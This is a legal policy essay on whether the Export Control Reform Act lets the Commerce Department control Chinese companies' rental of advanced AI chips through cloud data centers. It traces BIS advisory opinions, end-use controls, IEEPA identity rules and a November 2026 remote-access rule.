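# Whether the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department regulate access to cloud compute

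## What does ECRA control, and why has renting a chip not counted as exporting it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on the export of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used those rules to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. But companies can also rent chips over a network, and for years BIS treated such rental as a service outside its rules, so a Chinese company could lawfully train AI models on chips that it could not buy.

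BIS partly changed its position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Whether ECRA supports the rule, and how much further Commerce could go, depends largely on a few short definitions and on how BIS has read them since 2009.

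### Renting a chip

A data center operator buys chips and sells access to them. The customer logs in remotely, uploads a program and data, runs the job and downloads the result, which for an AI developer may be a trained model. The chips stay in the data center. In the most basic arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, a July 2026 note from the law firm Freshfields, describes data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that built their business on customers in places such as China, where the chips themselves could not be sent without a license.

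Buying an advanced chip is much harder than renting one. Anyone who sends such a chip to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country needs a license, wherever that company operates. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo, and it includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this control to November 2023. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore could not receive even one of these chips without BIS's permission, but it could rent thousands of them from a nearby data center. This difference in treatment is called the "remote access loophole" or "cloud loophole".

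One such deal involved INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, that the company had gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, housed in 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat bought the racks once it had lined up INF Tech as a customer, and INF Tech never took possession of the chips.

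One start-up's racks hold few chips by the standards of AI training. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tan also reports a larger deal, a $1.2 billion contract that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

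Nobody has a firm total for how much computing power China rents. The most widely used figure is 670,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. It appears in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, on a bill that would add remote access to the things ECRA controls. That amount would raise China's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026. IAPS took the number from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post published by The Substrate and based on press releases, earnings calls and news reports. The post is more cautious than the brief, stating as its main finding that the amount is unknown and offering 670,000 as the likely figure only if the reports are accurate. It also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that produced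 a figure of about 1 million. The two estimates lend some support to the order of magnitude, but both depend on public reporting, and some of the capacity in Malaysia may not yet be running.

As late as May 2026, Tan described these rentals as perfectly legal, even when the data center was in the United States. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

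### The two powers in the statute

Section 4812(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out what the President, acting through the Commerce Department, must control. It contains two separate grants of authority.

One of ECRA's powers covers "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. Under the EAR, that jurisdiction extends to everything inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and many foreign-made goods that contain US parts or come from US technology. It therefore includes an Nvidia chip in Jakarta.

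The other is a power over activities. It applies only to U.S. persons, meaning US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organized in the United States, and anyone located there. No item has to change hands, but the activity must relate to one of six subjects:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors
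- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Congress added the word "security" to the last of these in December 2022. Neither AI nor computing is on the list.

The definitions in section 4801 of the U.S. Code set the limits of the power over items. An item is "a commodity, software, or technology", and technology includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner, and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A reexport involves the same acts between two foreign countries. An in-country transfer is "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within a single foreign country.

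Two details of the drafting matter later. Congress wrote that an item "means" those three things, which excludes anything else, but that an export "includes" shipment and release, which leaves some room for other acts. Also, an in-country transfer involves no shipment. A chip can undergo one without leaving its rack if someone else starts to use it or its owner puts it to a different use.

### What BIS told the cloud industry

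BIS worked out its position on cloud computing in three advisory opinions issued before ECRA existed. An advisory opinion is a letter in which the agency tells one inquirer how the EAR apply to the facts they described.

The most important of them is BIS (2009), written on 13 January of that year. A company had asked five questions about businesses that let customers store data or run "pre-determined programs" on pooled computers over the internet, where the provider could not see what the customer was running.

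BIS said that providing access to cloud compute does not fall under the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and instructions that are not public, those would be exports.

BIS then concluded that providing the service could still be a prohibited activity. The EAR barred U.S. persons from providing services that they knew would directly assist missile programs in certain countries, or chemical and biological weapons anywhere, and cloud computing was not exempt. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that the service would provide such assistance. So from the start, BIS held that renting out computing could fall under its power over activities, even though its power over items did not cover it.

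The inquirer also asked who exports the data the machine produces. BIS relied on two definitions. The exporter is the person in the United States who has a principal party's authority to decide on and control the sending of an item abroad, and a principal party is one who gets the primary benefit of the transaction. A customer who downloads its results gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, because the exporter must be in the country. On the facts of the letter, then, nobody was the exporter. The law firms Nixon Peabody (2011) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) both drew the practical lesson that export compliance falls mostly on the cloud user. That works well enough for a user in Ohio but leaves a gap for one in Shanghai, who cannot be the exporter.

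Another question concerned computers exported under License Exception APP, a standing permission for exporting computers. Its terms prohibited nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, "either physically or computationally". BIS held that such a restriction, or a similar one in a license, continues to apply even when the owner uses the machine to provide a service that is outside the EAR. It then relaxed this rule for pooled systems, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached. The passage is a significant concession because it shows that BIS was already attaching conditions on remote use to the export of hardware. Later commentary on the opinion seldom mentions it.

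Finally, BIS told providers that they had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

In its opinion of 11 January 2011, BIS said that a cloud provider did not need licenses for foreign IT administrators on its staff who could see customers' controlled files. The question arose because, under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data and so cannot be the deemed exporter either. Burns (2011), the lawyer behind Export Law Blog, thought this was a plain mistake, because whoever gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if he exports nothing, which is why the rules use the word "deemed". His logic seems right, but the ruling stood. It covered only the customers' content, and DeButts,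 an export control lawyer, pointed out that a foreign employee's access to other controlled technology could still require a license.

In November 2014, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* concluded that no software is exported when customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the US server and gets processed data back. Technology might cross the border, but the program does not. Foreign government users could therefore run restricted encryption software on a US server without a license. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view "literalist", since someone who runs Photoshop remotely gets everything that a local copy would give, apart from a slight lag. Similarly, someone who rents a chip remotely gets nearly everything that having the chip would give.

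### The case that ECRA does not reach rental

Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, written while the new rule was still a rumor, makes the strongest argument against Commerce's power. ECRA lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology, and the post argues that computing capacity is none of these. The earlier export statutes had the same limits, BIS interpreted them in 2009 as excluding remote access, and Congress did not change them. On this view, controlling remote access would abandon a settled policy rather than close a loophole.

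ECRA's definition of technology includes information necessary for the "use" of an item. According to the post, BIS decided in 2004 that operating a controlled machine does not by itself transfer "use" technology, even though the operator learns something about using it. BIS counted six activities as use (operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing) and found a deemed export only where the foreign national got the information needed for all six. A customer who trains a model on rented chips learns nothing about overhauling them, so the customer does not receive "use" technology under that test.

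The claim about earlier statutes is roughly right for exports. The Export Administration Act, which ECRA replaced, defined an export as "an actual shipment, transfer, or transmission of goods or technology" out of the country, as preserved in the U.S. Code (2014). ECRA's wording is similar. However, the 2009 opinion interpreted the EAR, which BIS was then maintaining under emergency powers, and the EAR are the closer model for ECRA's vocabulary. BIS revised its definitions of "export", "reexport" and "transfer (in-country)" in 2016. Two years later, Congress put the same three terms into the statute and added nothing about services or remote access. Courts often presume that a legislature that reuses a term accepts its settled meaning, so this history favors Export Law Blog.

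It is less clear how settled that meaning was. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are letters from the director of a single BIS division, and BIS warned in 2009 that any change in the facts could change the answer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that all three opinions are specific to their facts and were never a comprehensive set of rules. The facts have since changed. Indosat bought 32 identifiable racks with a particular customer in mind, which is very different from a provider pooling its machines without knowing what runs on them.

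The more serious weakness is that the argument addresses computing capacity rather than the chip that produces it. Computing capacity may not be an item, but the chip is a commodity, and BIS can control where it goes, who receives it and what it is used for. The 2009 opinion does not discuss whether renting out a machine changes its end use or end user, and either change is enough for an in-country transfer. Its passage on License Exception APP weighs against the argument, because it suggests that BIS can control remote use through the hardware. Export Law Blog is probably right that renting out a chip does not export anything, but that does not mean BIS must ignore rental when it decides whether a chip may go to Malaysia.

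The post's last objection, that BIS could never find out who is logging in to a distant data center, is about enforcement and doesn't affect what the statute permits.

### Three cases

Much depends on who owns the data center and where it stands. In each of these cases the customer is a company headquartered in China:

- **Case A.** A Malaysian company rents out chips in its own data center in Malaysia, and no U.S. person takes part.
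- **Case B.** A US company rents out chips in its data center in Malaysia.
- **Case C.** A US company rents out chips in its data center in Virginia.

In case A, Commerce cannot use its power over activities because there is no U.S. person to regulate, so it can act only through its control of the chips. INF Tech's arrangement was close to this, although an American firm sold the servers. In case B, Commerce has two possible bases for regulation, because the chips have gone abroad and the provider is a U.S. person. In case C, the chips have never left the United States, so renting them involves no export or reexport. It is not an in-country transfer either, because that term applies only within a foreign country. Commerce is left with its power over the activities of U.S. persons, which is limited to the six listed subjects.

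Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, and much less evidence that they rent inside the United States, though he thinks they probably do. He explains that Chinese companies prefer to avoid American intelligence collection, which is easier within US borders. He argues that if a rule blocked rentals only in Malaysia, some of these companies would consider renting in Virginia.

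## Can Commerce regulate the cloud provider?

ECRA's power over the activities of U.S. persons seems the natural basis for regulating a cloud provider, since it covers services, but only those related to one of six subjects listed in the statute. Commerce could also act under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. In January 2024, Commerce proposed using IEEPA to require American providers to identify their foreign customers, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

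### From the statutory list to a license requirement

Since 1991, BIS has restricted what Americans may do for foreign weapons programs, even when they supply nothing that falls under the EAR. Congress wrote these restrictions into ECRA in 2018 and extended them to "foreign military intelligence services". BIS then issued *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which required a license for certain support to military intelligence.

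The December 2022 amendment inserted ", security, or" before "intelligence", according to the editorial note in the U.S. Code. This separated "military" from "intelligence". Previously, the phrase covered only foreign bodies that were both military and intelligence services. The list now covers ordinary armed forces, security services such as national police, and civilian spy agencies. Congress kept the word "specific" at the head of the list, where it applies to every entry.

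Under section 4813(d), Commerce must put a license requirement on the listed activities, except where another department's rules already authorize them. BIS does this through section 744.6 of the EAR, which requires U.S. persons to get a license to "support" work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or plants for chemical weapons precursors, with some variation by country. They also need a license to "support" a military-intelligence end use or end user in China, Russia and several other countries, and BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

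"Support" includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" one of these ends. Renting out a server easily counts as a service, but it is harder to determine who benefits and what the provider knows.

Export Law Blog argues that remote access will rarely meet the test, because a provider is unlikely to have direct knowledge that a customer is working on weapons. The post relies on the "directly assist" test from the time of the 2009 opinion. The current wording is looser, and awareness of a high probability still counts as knowledge. But the post is probably right about most rentals, because a provider of raw computing power usually cannot see what its customers run.

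BIS can partly get around the knowledge requirement. Section 744.6(c) lets it "inform" U.S. persons, by individual letter or Federal Register notice, that an activity needs a license because it could involve support for a listed end use. BIS used this power in October 2022 against Chinese chipmaking. A U.S. person now needs a license to ship or service even foreign-made equipment that will help make advanced chips at a Chinese company's plant in China. BIS said such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. For the license requirement to apply, the U.S. person must know certain facts about the plant, but need not know of any link to a weapons program. For some equipment, the requirement applies whatever the end use.

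*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a rule that BIS proposed in July of that year, would have used the wider power Congress had given the bureau. It would have extended the support controls to foreign militaries and military production in countries under US arms embargo, and to the civilian and military intelligence agencies of 45 countries. BIS listed information technology services for "ordinary business activities" among the services to intelligence agencies that would need a license, so an American cloud company would have needed one to run a Chinese intelligence agency's payroll.

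The proposal did not take effect. The version of section 744.6 in force on 13 August 2026 had last changed in January 2025, and it still covered only military intelligence. BIS had also planned to put its controls on intelligence end users in a new section 744.24, but it used that number for remote access in the November 2026 rule. BIS has therefore still not used most of the authority Congress added in December 2022 in its controls on U.S. persons.

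### The May 2025 statement

BIS applied these controls to AI training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in China and other Country Group D:5 countries. It then described three situations that may require a license:

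- Someone exports, reexports or transfers chips to a provider of IaaS, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Chips already in a provider's possession undergo an in-country transfer, and the person making the transfer knows that they will go to the same purpose.
- A U.S. person provides a service, knowing that it may assist the training of a model for such a company.

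At the head of the list, BIS set a further condition that there must be knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence end use or end user. A provider therefore needs a license only if it knows both whom the training is for and what the model will be used for. Without this condition, the last item on the list would cover nearly all AI training that an American provider hosts for Chinese companies. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the condition the same way in *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, and takes knowledge to mean actual knowledge or reason to know.

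Suppose an American provider rents chips to a Shanghai start-up that trains a model to assess loans. The provider knows that its customer is Chinese and that the job is AI training, but neither fact requires it to get a license. If the start-up mentions that the model will sort intercepted messages for a military intelligence unit, the provider must stop and apply for one. Cases between these two are harder to judge. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" and referred them to a list of red flags that should prompt further questions.

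The statement, which BIS described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, created no new prohibition. BIS had warned in its 2009 letter about services that assist weapons programs, and the statement added a finding that hosting AI training can be such a service.

BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List for training such models for Chinese customers, even if the companies had broken no rule. Foreign parties on the list need a license to receive US goods. For a Malaysian data center that depends on American chips, the threat of listing may be a stronger deterrent than section 744.6, which does not apply to it.

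The statement appears to remain in effect. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, still listed it as adopted. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule rescinding the AI Diffusion rule, and the summary of the new rule does not mention the statement.

### Could BIS bar service to every Chinese customer?

In a 2023 post, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that BIS could go much further, and that it "arguably" had the authority to stop U.S. persons from giving anyone in China access to advanced chips through the cloud. CSET sketched an amendment to section 744.6 that would restrict support for the design, development, production or operation of any item in or by China if the support involved a controlled AI chip. It reasoned that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which promotes technology sharing between companies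 and the armed forces, makes it likely that the military will get whatever companies develop. It added that the December 2022 amendment had strengthened BIS's claim to this authority.

The statute covers activity "relating to" a specific military, security or intelligence service, a loose phrase that does not require the U.S. person to deal with a foreign military directly. The chipmaking controls also lend the argument some support. If BIS may treat work at any advanced Chinese chip plant as possible support for weapons, it could treat training any advanced Chinese model the same way. Its May 2025 determination would be a first step toward doing so.

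But a Chinese company might rent chips to train a shopping assistant. To bring that rental within the list, BIS would have to name a military, security or intelligence service to which it relates. BIS could answer that the Chinese army might someday use the model, or the skills the company gained by building it. The same is true of almost anything a capable Chinese technology company does, so on that reading the list would exclude very little in China and the word "specific" would have no effect. Congress limited BIS's power over Americans' activities to a list of subjects, though it put no such limit on BIS's power over items. A reading that makes the list irrelevant to a whole country is therefore hard to accept.

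BIS took a narrower approach in 2024, when it was drafting under the amended statute and had every reason to use its full authority. One of its examples of military production was helping an electronics company develop chips that a country's armed services had ordered. For companies that only support a military, BIS proposed to restrict Americans' help only if the company was on the Entity List. The chipmaking controls are a more aggressive precedent, but BIS's adoption of them does not show that the statute permits them. They also deal with sending and servicing equipment, and extending them to the rental of computers for any purpose would be a large step.

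CSET's "arguably" overstates the legal case for a ban on all Chinese customers. BIS would have a stronger case if it identified particular AI developers that work for the Chinese military or police and required a license to serve them. It can already do this by notice for developers tied to military intelligence. For those tied to the rest of the military or to the police, it would first have to amend section 744.6, as it proposed in 2024.

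CSET did not recommend the ban either. It thought that controlling access for all of China was not feasible and might do harm, for several practical reasons:

- **Foreign subsidiaries.** A separately established foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a U.S. person, although its American employees, managers and directors are. A mere foreign branch counts as part of the American company.
- **Foreign providers.** A provider with no Americans involved in the sale is out of reach. One that has some could take them off its China sales team.
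- **Knowledge of the customer.** Providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. They would be liable only if BIS discovered afterwards that they had known.

No other country has an equivalent control on its own citizens' activities, so American providers would bear most of the cost. CSET also called U.S. persons the "only legal hook" for cloud services under the EAR. BIS has since used its control on chips as another legal basis. As part of that control, the November 2026 rule requires data centers to do due diligence on their customers.

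### Identifying customers under IEEPA

Unlike ECRA's item controls, IEEPA applies even when no item moves or changes use. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702, the President may regulate or prohibit the use of, dealings in, or transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", if the person or the property is subject to US jurisdiction. A Chinese company that pays for a cloud account holds a contractual right to use it. The President can therefore regulate the rental as a transaction, even if the chips never move and the provider sends no software. The section also lets the President require people to keep records and file reports on such transactions.

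President Trump used this authority on 19 January 2021 in Executive Order 13984, the *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. It relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, in place since April 2015. The concern at the time was hacking. When it first asked for comments, the Department of Commerce (2021) explained that foreigners were obtaining or reselling accounts with American IaaS providers and using them to attack American targets. The order required Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

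President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. The order used the amount of computing in a training run as a proxy for those capabilities and set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations.

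BIS combined the two tasks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January at 89 FR 5698. It planned to put the rule in part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, separate from the EAR, which begin at part 730. American providers would have had to verify the identity of any foreign person with an interest in an IaaS account and keep records. The 2021 order listed the details involved, such as names, addresses, means of payment and customers' IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models.

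Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes two further features. Providers would have had to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks, so customers could not easily avoid them by buying through a reseller. The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", meaning prohibitions or conditions on particular foreign customers or on whole foreign jurisdictions.

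Special measures are the closest Commerce has come to proposing a power to cut off cloud customers directly, but their purpose was to deter malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company that trained a large commercial model would have been reported to Commerce, but it would not have needed a license. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, writing for CSET, supported the identity checks despite their limitations and urged BIS to delay the reporting of AI training until allies had agreed to adopt similar rules.

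The identity checks would also have made section 744.6 more effective. Liability under that section depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that never asks who its customers are will seldom know enough to be liable. A provider that had verified that an account belonged to a contractor for Chinese military intelligence, for example, could hardly deny knowing it.

Little of this remains active. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which called for the reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed". Executive Order 13984 seems to have survived, though its current status is hard to confirm. The proposal had not led to a final rule by February 2026, according to FR Tracker, a database of Federal Register documents. Without a final rule, the 2021 order instructs Commerce but imposes no duty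 on cloud providers.

A future President could use IEEPA more broadly, but Commerce could not do so on its own, because the statute gives the power to the President. The national emergency declared in 2015 concerns cyberattacks and would be a poor basis for stopping ordinary AI training, so the President would probably need to declare a new one. IEEPA also does not let the President regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". A Chinese customer could argue that its training data and finished model fall within that exception. The argument is not frivolous, although the examples listed in the exception, such as films, photographs and news feeds, do not much resemble the rental of computing power.

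### Applying the two powers

In case A, where a Malaysian company rents out chips in Malaysia and no U.S. person takes part, section 744.6 does not apply. If the company hired an American to run its China sales, that person would have to comply, but the company would not. The 2024 proposal would have covered the company only if it resold an American provider's service. IEEPA itself may reach further, because it covers property subject to U.S. jurisdiction. BIS relied on emergency powers for years to control American goods abroad, and a President might claim the same power over American chips in a Malaysian data center, though neither executive order attempted this.

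In case B, where a US company rents out chips in its data center in Malaysia, the answer depends on how the company is organized. If it runs the data center itself or through a branch, it is a U.S. person and needs a license whenever it knows that a customer's work supports a listed end use. If it runs the data center through a separate Malaysian company, that company is not a U.S. person and the case is much like case A, though the parent and any American staff must still avoid supporting a listed end use themselves. An American provider can therefore reduce its exposure to section 744.6 by setting up a foreign subsidiary, which is one reason a control on the chips would be harder to avoid.

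In case C, where the data center is in Virginia, BIS has jurisdiction over the provider. CSET notes that even a data center there owned by a Chinese cloud company is a U.S. person. But the closed list still lets the provider rent as many chips as it likes to a company from Shanghai that is training a commercial model, unless the provider knows of a military-intelligence or weapons use. The November 2026 rule does not change this, because the chips stay in the United States. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

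IEEPA would make the most difference here because the President could use it to regulate the rental of computing power itself. Even the modest 2024 proposal would have required providers in Virginia to identify their Chinese customers. They still have no general duty to do so.

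## Can Commerce control cloud access by licensing the chips in data centers?

A data center in Malaysia can't rent out an Nvidia chip until someone ships the chip there. That shipment is an export or reexport of a commodity, so ECRA lets Commerce require a license for it. Commerce can make the license depend on who will use the chip remotely, without having to argue that the rental itself is an export.

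BIS has used end-use controls in this way for decades. An exporter needs a license for otherwise ordinary goods that it knows will go into certain foreign missile programs, even though building a missile, like renting out a server, is not itself an export. Commerce's power is less certain over a chip that has already arrived and isn't being moved.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration applied this method worldwide in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion rule, which it published on 15 January 2025. It required licenses for advanced chips and set quotas for many countries. BIS expressed the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a country's standard quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000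 high-end chips, and the country could double it by giving the US government certain assurances.

The rule dealt with remote access through a certificate tied to chip shipments. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the company receiving the chips in certain transactions had to certify that it would make no transfers, including through IaaS access, outside a list of 18 destinations. If the planned shipments exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. The certificate thus treated renting out a chip as a way of transferring it, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 opinion that cloud computing is a service outside the EAR.

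BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications that its non-enforcement policy required, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

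The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of a provision that applies the EAR to advanced chips made with US technology, even in foreign factories. Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, so Commerce's authority over a chip in Jakarta often depends on this provision.

### Conditions on chips sold to China

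In January 2026, BIS made some chips easier to sell to China and attached conditions on remote use. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, comparable chips and weaker ones. BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses for these exports. It now reviews them case by case when the chips go from the United States to users in China or Macau, if the applicant meets several conditions. Three of them concern the cloud:

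- The applicant must list the intended IaaS customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
- The applicant must confirm that military users, military-intelligence users and certain blacklisted parties will not get remote access, and must describe how the recipient will screen its customers.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that it will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

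The last condition controls what a customer makes with the chip. BIS no longer controls model weights as a separate category, because the November 2026 rule removed the classification that the AI Diffusion rule had created for them. But BIS can still use a license condition to restrict weights produced with particular chips. It cited its authority under ECRA to require licenses and take other actions needed to carry out the statute. An exporter that accepts the condition to get a license would also have difficulty objecting to it later.

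BIS calls the cloud customers "remote end users" of the chips, which suggests that renting a chip to someone new changes its end user.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for sites that Chinese companies run outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get a license for H200s in Shenzhen more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule's release, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

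In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual, but it probably does not by itself make the rule invalid, because Commerce issued the rule and ECRA gives the underlying power to the President, acting through Commerce.

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Indirect access counts too, so a data center cannot avoid the rule by renting out its computing power through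 a reseller.

The requirement applies whether or not the supplier knows what the customer will do with the chips, unlike BIS's controls on support for weapons programs and military intelligence, which depend on that knowledge. A Shanghai start-up that trains a model to assess loans triggers the requirement if it rents enough computing power. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

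The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where its staff log in. It covers a Shenzhen company's office in Dublin but not a Dutch bank's employees working temporarily in Shanghai. Joint ventures are harder to classify. BIS uses the same headquarters test for physical shipments, and Baker McKenzie points out that BIS's May 2026 guidance on those shipments did not settle whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company".

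BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption will be hard to police, since the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model. Providers will probably have to rely heavily on what customers tell them.

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, but under its January policy it presumes it will deny licenses to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's site in Malaysia. BIS presented the new rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipment, but remote access is still easier to license.

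A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The license requirement is an ordinary control on destinations and raises few questions under ECRA. It also lets Commerce ask about cloud customers and set conditions before most new chips reach Southeast Asia.

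### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 TPP. The AI Diffusion quota implies the same figure, because 790,000,000 TPP divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800 each. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

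12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold is low by the standards of AI training. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would be about three times the threshold even if each were only as powerful as an H100, and Blackwell chips are much more powerful. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as The Substrate tentatively estimated, they would have to spread them across about 880 data centers to keep each one under the threshold.

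Providers cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to a Chinese customer in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia. If the two sites work as one system, the total of 1,000 exceeds the threshold. Otherwise the sites are counted separately, and neither reaches it.

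BIS is less clear about whether the computing power rented by several Chinese customers is added together. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one part of its explanation and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own allowance, ten unrelated Chinese companies could rent 700 H100s each from the same data center without triggering the rule. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so a combined total seems the better reading. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up computing power, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

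### New shipments and new customers

Commerce's authority is strongest before a chip reaches the data center. Sending the chip there is plainly an export or reexport, and the supplier's knowledge about future customers is the kind of fact BIS uses in its other end-use controls. Export Law Blog's objection about computing capacity does not apply to a license for the chip, and BIS accepted limits on remote use as a term of export in its 2009 opinion.

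BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and that seems fair for new shipments. An opponent could object that Commerce is using the chip as a pretext for regulating a service that Congress left out of the statute. But every end-use control affects conduct that is not an export, and ECRA's list of six subjects does not limit Commerce's power over items.

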